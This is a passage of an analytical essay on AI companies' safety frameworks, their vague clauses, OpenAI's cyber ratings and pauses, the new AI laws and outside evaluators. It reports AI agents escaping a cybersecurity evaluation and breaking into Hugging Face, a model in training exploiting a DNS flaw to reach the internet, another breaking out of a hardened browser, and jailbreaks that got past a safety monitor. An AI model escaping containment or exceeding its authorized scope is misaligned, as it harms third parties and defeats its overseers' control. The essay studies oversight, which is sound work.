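- In a simulated network called Cyber Range, it carries out whole attacks. It solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, but OpenAI considers that necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders. Irregular, an outside security company, ran a harder set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI could have cited that result to justify a lower rating, but it chose High because it could not rule out that the model had that level of ability.

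The choice had a commercial cost. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately, but OpenAI delayed full access through its API, the interface that lets customers build the model into their own software and run it at scale. OpenAI also sent some risky requests to a weaker model and asked frequent users of advanced cyber functions to verify their identity. On a deliberately difficult set of user prompts, only 37% of those flagged by OpenAI's monitor belonged in the restricted categories.

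OpenAI was less cautious about whether the safeguards worked. In 1,375 hours of searching, outside testers found six universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the monitor on every request in a test set. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, this jailbreak succeeded on 78% of requests. OpenAI released the model anyway because it expected its other layers of monitoring and enforcement to catch people who used such methods.

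That may have been a sound judgement, but the framework gives outsiders no way to check it. OpenAI required only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the phrase would describe what is needed at any level of danger. A company can more readily declare that a threshold has been crossed if it has wide discretion over what must happen next.

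### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The same release led to the first prominent accusation that a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53. The accusation concerns one row of a table in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The row lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for models at the High level in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards should stop a model from evading human control or causing severe harm while OpenAI's own staff use it.

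That entry has no condition about autonomy. But the neighboring column describes the risk that a model might bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to complete a long series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High but had not put the misalignment safeguards in place, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it said this model had not shown. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

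OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and that it would make its meaning clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

There is a good case that the clause's wording is ambiguous. OpenAI headed the column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard can reasonably be read as applying only to the risk beside it. Ten months before the dispute, the forum post on the 2025 rewrite said that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and that trying to interpret the text gave a confusing result. OpenAI therefore didn't invent the ambiguity to excuse the release.

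However, another part of the framework supports the Midas Project. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI may use in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI was meant to demonstrate a model's limited autonomy as part of the safeguards process, not to skip the process because of it. The practical difference may be small, since OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But a report would have required the company to explain the argument and its limits. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for such a report.

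OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It took the precaution for cyber ability because it could not rule out the danger. It took no precaution for long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had this ability, although it lacked robust tests or thresholds for it and relied on substitutes.

GPT-5.3-Codex showed signs of autonomy. OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testing center saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could run a serious attack without direction, but the "cannot rule out" standard requires much less than proof.

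An honest company might still treat cyber ability and autonomy differently. OpenAI had agreed on warning levels only for cyber ability, and if it assumed that every unmeasured ability was present, it would have to apply every safeguard to every model. That defense would be stronger if OpenAI had stated in advance which doubts would trigger precautions. Instead, it explained its interpretation in a document published with the release that the interpretation permitted.

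The correction also didn't depend on research. A drafter could have quickly added "if the model also has long-range autonomy", but OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 text almost seven months after it promised to clarify it. Scientific uncertainty can't explain that delay, though slow paperwork or a plan to fix everything in one rewrite could.

The dispute also shows how hard it is to prove a breach. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only allows or encourages. They concluded that it guarantees no mitigation. The misalignment clause was among the firmer ones because OpenAI used the word "require", but the company could still argue that the clause did not apply.

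### Ratings that went the other way

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in the company's tests the model could find flaws and parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on its own. Irregular also found that it struggled with well-defended targets. OpenAI warned that no evaluation can cover every real-world scenario, and began with a limited release coordinated with the US government.

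In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a popular repository for open-source AI tools. KQED reports that the agents took more than 17,000 actions within hours, and that OpenAI said the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

The June rating may still have been right, because Sol acted alongside a stronger model and OpenAI reserves Critical for a model that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. But the breach showed that the company had relied too heavily on test results to judge what its models couldn't do. It also exposed a weakness in thresholds based only on ability, since a model below the Critical level can still do harm by attacking a target that nobody asked it to attack.

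Anthropic, too, judged that its 2026 models had not crossed a higher threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. This judgment is hard to interpret because the answer mattered much less after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February. With less to lose from saying "yes", Anthropic had less reason to distort the evidence, which makes its "no" somewhat more believable. But the decision no longer tests whether the company would accept a major setback when in doubt, since the policy no longer imposes one.

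### Astra and the duty to halt

Astra, an unreleased model, was the hardest test of OpenAI's framework. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before.

OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards, but it did not stop all work on Astra. It announced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet them.

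Whether this honored the clause depends on points OpenAI left open. In the framework, OpenAI didn't specify whether the halt begins when a model might be Critical or only when the company concludes that it is. Nor did it specify where the new standard must be published, who must approve it, or how detailed it must be. If the list of controls counted as a specification, OpenAI met the condition for resuming work in the same announcement in which it warned about the model. But if the standard had to appear in the framework, OpenAI continued developing a Critical model without the required standard.

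In practice, OpenAI could end the halt by its own action, and outsiders could not tell whether it had done enough, even though the halt clause had read like one of the firmest promises in any framework. The missing details were procedural, so the company could have settled them in 2025 without knowing anything about Astra.

OpenAI's later conduct was more cautious than its interpretation of the clause. It gathered more evidence instead of leaving the question open, and on 1 September it declared the model Critical in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown ones while solving it. In a separate assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on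 the underlying computer. By then a lower rating would have been hard to defend, so the early warning on 7 August is better evidence of candor than the September declaration.

OpenAI released the model two days after the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", so the restriction applied mainly to advanced cybersecurity work, which the company initially limited to a small group of testers.

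Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could still mistakenly interrupt other customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, and would stop flagged tasks outright for API customers. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its simulations based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

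A Critical rating, the most alarming in the framework, can even help sell a model to security specialists, because they buy it for its power. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another Critical model, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists the accomplishments OpenAI announced with the release, including finding 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser.

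### What the pauses cost and what required them

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 disrupted its work more than its ratings did. Immediately after discovering its models' role in the Hugging Face breach, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

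OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no financial figure. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, said researchers could not continue until their work met the new requirements, "as long as it takes".

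No clause clearly required the two-week pause, and OpenAI cites none. *Path to Astra* links the pause to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The pause that most closely matched a clause was the partial stop on Astra, which OpenAI announced as a response to its findings under the framework.

By then OpenAI was under heavy pressure. On 4 August, three days before the Astra announcement, a group of state attorneys general sent it the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). They accused it of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and warned that it might have broken state and federal law. They also quoted reports that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. According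 to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI replied that its new measures were not solely a response to the breach. That is plausible, since Astra's abilities were alarming in themselves. But with R so high, even a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have paused something.

The September pause is harder to attribute to pressure alone. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

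OpenAI detected this escape quickly and by itself, and no comparable break-in at another firm pressured it to act. Stopping for 11 days was a large response to such an escape, so this is probably the best evidence that OpenAI would accept a real setback because of the danger. It isn't conclusive, because a second major breach would have been disastrous for the company, which gave it a reason to stop whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

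OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the model had been due for release in October but had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI used the model as an example of how it delays a release when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". OpenAI didn't cite a clause of the framework, but one may have applied if GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical, because the framework requires Critical models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, including the risk of misalignment.

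These decisions show that OpenAI sometimes stops when it sees danger, but they don't show whether its clauses are vague out of honest uncertainty or strategy. A company that writes vague clauses to keep its freedom can still use that freedom to be careful. Defenders of discretion could fairly say that in 2026 OpenAI did more than its text clearly required, and faster than anyone could have revised the text. Critics could answer that a pause that no clause required gives outsiders no grounds to demand another.

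In February, OpenAI decided that its framework did not require misalignment safeguards for the internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. Those safeguards would probably have been expensive, judging roughly by the 20% computing overhead of the company's new monitoring, whereas the precaution it took against cyber misuse was easier to combine with selling the model. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new monitoring, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. But the safeguards OpenAI declined in February might not have prevented the July breach, which began in an evaluation and may have fallen outside "large-scale internal deployment".

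### What the new laws require

The threat of fines gives lawyers a reason to loosen a framework's wording, so the change in legal force should work as a natural experiment.

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must follow a published framework, justify material changes to it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A 2025 California Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that would require developers to include capability thresholds, but the law lets companies set those thresholds themselves. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law demands little more than choosing a voluntary plan, being honest about it, and not violating it.

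The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Vague wording makes this exception easier to use because a company has less trouble showing that it reasonably believed it had complied. OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex would fit this exception well.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same general model. It takes effect in January 2027 and covers both false statements and failures to report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

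The EU's Code of Practice requires more precision. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and must record how and why it changes its framework. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If fines affect how companies draft their frameworks, the European fines should have a much larger effect.

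Companies can copy much of the required text from a sample framework that METR (2025) published. It is based mainly on the European code and has model wording and blank sections for companies to complete. Companies can't use it to decide where a biological threshold should lie, but with it available, they have few excuses for being unclear about process.

### Whether legal force made the texts vaguer

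Zhu's counts from before and after SB 53 took effect show no sudden shift towards weaker texts. But the comparison may miss an effect of the law, because companies could anticipate it. xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened commitments in August and September 2025, shortly before the governor signed the bill, and Zhu counts those revisions in the period before the law.

A move toward vaguer wording would not clearly distinguish strategic vagueness from honest uncertainty, because an honest company might also loosen its text on legal advice. The experiment also has almost no control group, since the law took effect for all the large developers at once, while competition was growing and models were approaching the thresholds.

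Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025, while Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, which allows a partial comparison. If legal commitments made companies loosen their texts, the signatories should have weakened theirs more than Meta did. In the 2026 revisions that Zhu compared, Anthropic and Microsoft mostly weakened existing commitments, while Meta strengthened slightly more than it weakened. But Google DeepMind also strengthened more than it weakened in April 2026. Meta's earlier text was also less developed than Anthropic's, so it had more room to improve. Four companies are too few to show that the code had any effect.

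Companies have also responded by writing more than one document. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate. The compliance framework covered cyberattacks, which Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy two months later. Someone who read only the policy could therefore conclude that Anthropic had abandoned the subject, even though it had a commitment in the compliance framework.

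Lawyers have good reasons to separate a stable legal text from a policy that researchers want to revise. But this separation also lets a company put its minimum duties in the legal text, where a breach is punishable, and its more ambitious promises in the policy, where a breach probably isn't. To find out whether Anthropic has done this, someone would have to compare each commitment in both documents over time, which most readers can't do without the compliance texts Anthropic has withdrawn.

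OpenAI also changed its position on SB 53, lobbying against it in 2025 and then asking California to strengthen it in August 2026. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might hinder OpenAI's competitors and help it look responsible after the Hugging Face breach. But a company facing a collective-action problem would make the same request. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the breach had fallen outside the state's existing disclosure and enforcement rules, so OpenAI was at least asking for more regulation where its own conduct had exposed a gap.

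A court ruling on the GPT-5.3-Codex clause would allow a cleaner experiment because it would settle the meaning of one disputed sentence on a known date. Other developers with similar clauses would then have to decide whether to make theirs clearer or less binding.

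## What companies knew privately and what they did to learn more

An outsider can only guess from a company's wording and conduct what it knew when it wrote a clause, but private records can show this directly. If a company says that nobody can yet define a threshold while its own staff work to a number, ignorance doesn't explain the vague clause. But ignorance is probably the explanation if internal documents show the staff disagreeing by a factor of a hundred about where the threshold lies.

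A search that finds an unpublished number is much more informative than one that finds nothing. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that investigators would find such a number at 30% of strategically vague companies and at 2% of honestly uncertain ones, where it might be one employee's guess that nobody else believed. Finding a number would multiply the odds of strategic vagueness by 15. Finding none would multiply them by 0.70 / 0.98, or about 0.71, so a reader who began at even odds would still give strategic vagueness a 42% chance.

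A company's files can also be empty because lawyers told staff not to write things down, or because nobody wanted to know, like the dictator-game players who declined free information about the other player's payment. It therefore matters whether the company tried to find out.

### ExxonMobil's climate forecasts

The clearest precedent comes from the oil industry. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal company documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Seven internal memos and five published papers contained a total of 16 temperature forecasts. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts and took the other four from outside research.

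Supran and colleagues compared the warming in each forecast with the actual warming up to 2019. They counted a forecast as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. A forecast can also miss because carbon dioxide emissions were above or below the assumed level, so they used a second test that compared the warming per unit of extra heating. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table is counted once, instead of each emissions scenario, 10 of 12 passed the first and 9 of 12 passed the second. The share of accurate forecasts was between 63% and 83%, depending on the test and the way of counting.

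They also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% means perfect agreement with observations and 0% means it did no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72% on one measure and 75% on the other, compared with 69% on both for 18 academic and government forecasts.

How sure the scientists were at the time matters more for judging honesty than how accurate their forecasts were, because a forecaster can be sincerely wrong or right by luck. The company's forecasts had an uncertainty of about ±21%, compared with ±16% for independent researchers. The company's range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming.

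| Subject | What company scientists reported | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of warming | 0.20°C per decade on average | In 2000, too little understanding "to make reasonable predictions" |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004, uncertainties still limited any judgment of the human role |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | In 1982, about 1.3°C more warming | In 2015, "We do not really know" the difference in effects |
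| Carbon people could still emit while limiting warming to 2°C | 251 to 716 billion tonnes from 2015 to 2100 | No warning that Supran and colleagues know of |

The forecasts show what the company knew. A 1988 internal memo gives unusually explicit evidence of its motive, describing a public position that would "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

Five of the twelve documents were published papers, so the knowledge wasn't entirely secret. But executives told everybody else something different from what scientists wrote for specialists. Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard supported the study. These ties are a reason to ask whether the surviving documents are representative, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

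ExxonMobil and its defenders have denied that the company accurately foresaw the threat, and Supran and colleagues offer their figures as a refutation. A convincing reply would have to show that the memos were unrepresentative or that the public statements meant something narrower than they seem to.

The tobacco industry left similar evidence. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a US federal judge, drawing heavily on internal documents, found that the leading cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

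Neither case shows what AI companies do. Both are famous because investigators found a gap between a company's files and its public statements. Nobody keeps a list of companies whose files and statements matched, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common such gaps are. ExxonMobil was also forecasting a physical quantity that independent researchers were forecasting too, while an AI threshold often concerns an ability that no model yet has. And ExxonMobil publicly played down the danger of its products, whereas AI companies openly warn about the dangers of theirs. A vague safety clause might instead conceal how little a company is prepared to give up because of those dangers.

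The precedents show that such evidence can take decades to emerge. Journalists uncovered the Exxon memos in 2015, 38 years after the earliest was written. The first AI safety framework dates from 2023, so the lack of a comparable discovery means very little.

### Private records from AI companies

No known record from an AI company is comparable to the Exxon memos. Such a record would contain a number for something the company publicly says it cannot define, and ideally a reason for withholding that number.

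Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, seemed a likely source of evidence about what the company knew privately. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. On the eighth day of the trial, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the jury heard from a former employee who had worked on safety, a board member who had voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, and an expert on nonprofit governance. All three suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission.

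The most specific testimony about safety came from Campbell, a former OpenAI employee. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model was not a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. Under questioning, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

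This is evidence that a safety process once failed, not that anyone wrote a vague clause while knowing a precise number. The incident involved GPT-4, so it probably predates OpenAI's first framework. Other witnesses disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*).

The trial was never likely to settle the question. ABC News quotes the judge telling the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the verdict did not address safety.

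Current and former employees have mostly described pressures and attitudes, as Karnofsky did at Anthropic, and none appears to have revealed an internal threshold. This is weak evidence of honest uncertainty, about as strong as the 0.71 in the example or weaker, because nobody has searched the companies' files.

Companies know more about their tests than they publish. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the methods and results of many biological evaluations were opaque. Companies may be withholding some details to keep dangerous information from attackers, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains all of the opacity. Withholding a test method is different from withholding a threshold, though it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company could have set one.

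Anthropic has made it harder to hide a gap between its private and public accounts. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees receive the unredacted version of each risk report. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. If years pass and none of those readers object, that will be better evidence that the two accounts match than if only a small committee had seen the reports.

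### A wet-lab trial with 153 novices

A company troubled by uncertainty should fund research to reduce it, especially if the results could be unfavorable to the company. The best example so far is a trial that tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked on separate tasks with harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

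Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because the trial was too small to show much when so few people succeeded. It was designed for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have been an increase from 6.6% to about 12%.

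The other results slightly favor the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models used by novices, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

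The trial leaves more uncertainty about later models and more skilled users. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyze, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, funded the study along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorized publication. Staff from six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped with the design and operations.

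Anthropic cited this trial when it explained why it was rewriting its policy in February 2026. The company said it had supported the work. That support apparently came through the Forum and Anthropic's own staff, since Hong and colleagues list no direct grant from the company.

The companies' support is moderate evidence that their uncertainty was honest. They helped run a public experiment that could have shown their models to be dangerous, and Anthropic called the results ambiguous when it could have presented the headline figure as reassuring. However, ambiguity was also useful to Anthropic by then, because it was one of its reasons for dropping the pause commitment.

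By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That would be expensive for a university but not for the largest AI companies acting together. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

Companies' individual efforts have been uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven companies and credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The list probably understates OpenAI's work, since Hong and colleagues cite a human study that OpenAI published in January 2024.

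### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers with enough access could compare what a company knows privately with what it says publicly. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or trust decides whether the redactions are heavy enough to require a review.

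A model's ability to help design a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger a review. Neither would a model that had automated Anthropic's research, if the report on it were published in full. The second exemption makes some sense, because anyone can criticize a fully published report. But ordinary readers can't question the staff, and a report without redactions can still omit things that nobody chose to write down.

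Anthropic defends the narrow duty by pointing out that no established organizations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organizations would help create them. They think Anthropic is, for now, "grading its own homework".

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, the same access as employees. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

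According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and which Anthropic would pay directly. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

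The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has more limited access and needs approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, although the policy doesn't seem to have required this review unless the trust asked for it.

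Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. The final terms with METR suggest that Anthropic could protect them with much less control.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Under its agreement, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable.

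Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Being able to report a refusal is valuable because, as in Dye's model, silence protects a company only while outsiders think it may have nothing to disclose.

All these agreements came after the Hugging Face breach, when both companies had strong reasons to look open, so signing them is only modest evidence of good faith. What the embedded evaluators find may be more informative, but they are better placed to find an unpublished risk estimate than to explain a vague clause. Their job is to assess risk, and METR has no access to Anthropic's legally privileged information, which is probably where any record of why a lawyer changed "will" to "may" would be.

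### Positions on laws that would fix definitions

An honestly uncertain company may oppose a bad definition, but it should be fairly willing to let an independent body set or interpret the terms. Anthropic endorses this in principle. Its policy says the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. The company also planned to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with rules that become stricter as the risk increases.

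Anthropic's own drafting is more guarded. Laws such as California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, but Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term in its "plain meaning" and leaves the legal definitions to separate documents. Anthropic could have adopted a statutory definition with little extra research. It may want the policy to cover different dangers from the law, or to keep a voluntary promise from becoming a legal one.

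Lobbying offers little evidence beyond that. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2024 Anthropic helped push amendments to an earlier California safety bill to ease concerns about burdens on developers, but a company could want a less burdensome law without wanting it to be vaguer. OpenAI's reversal on SB 53 is just as hard to interpret. A company's private comments on a particular definition would be much better evidence, especially if it told lawmakers that a threshold was impossible to define while using one internally.

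### Research as a way to delay

Critics can reply that funding research proves little, because companies can also use research to delay action. ExxonMobil, for example, employed good climate scientists, built models that one of those scientists called "state of the art" and published some of the results, while its executives told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. Cigarette makers also promised in 1954 to fund research into smoking and health. Someone who looked only at research budgets could have concluded that ExxonMobil and the cigarette makers were honestly trying to learn the truth.

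This objection is weaker for AI companies' existing biological safeguards, because Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions without waiting for the result of the wet-lab trial. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, a month before the trial began, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while the trial was still running. The objection is stronger for the safeguards that Anthropic once promised for more dangerous models, where the lack of a clear answer helped to justify a looser commitment.

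A company can make its research more convincing by announcing in advance what it will do in response to each possible result, including an unclear one. Before a trial like this one, it might promise to keep its safeguards unless the top of the estimated range fell below a 1.5-fold increase in success. The range reached 2.62-fold, so the safeguards would have stayed, and the company would have gained nothing from running a study too small to give a clear answer.
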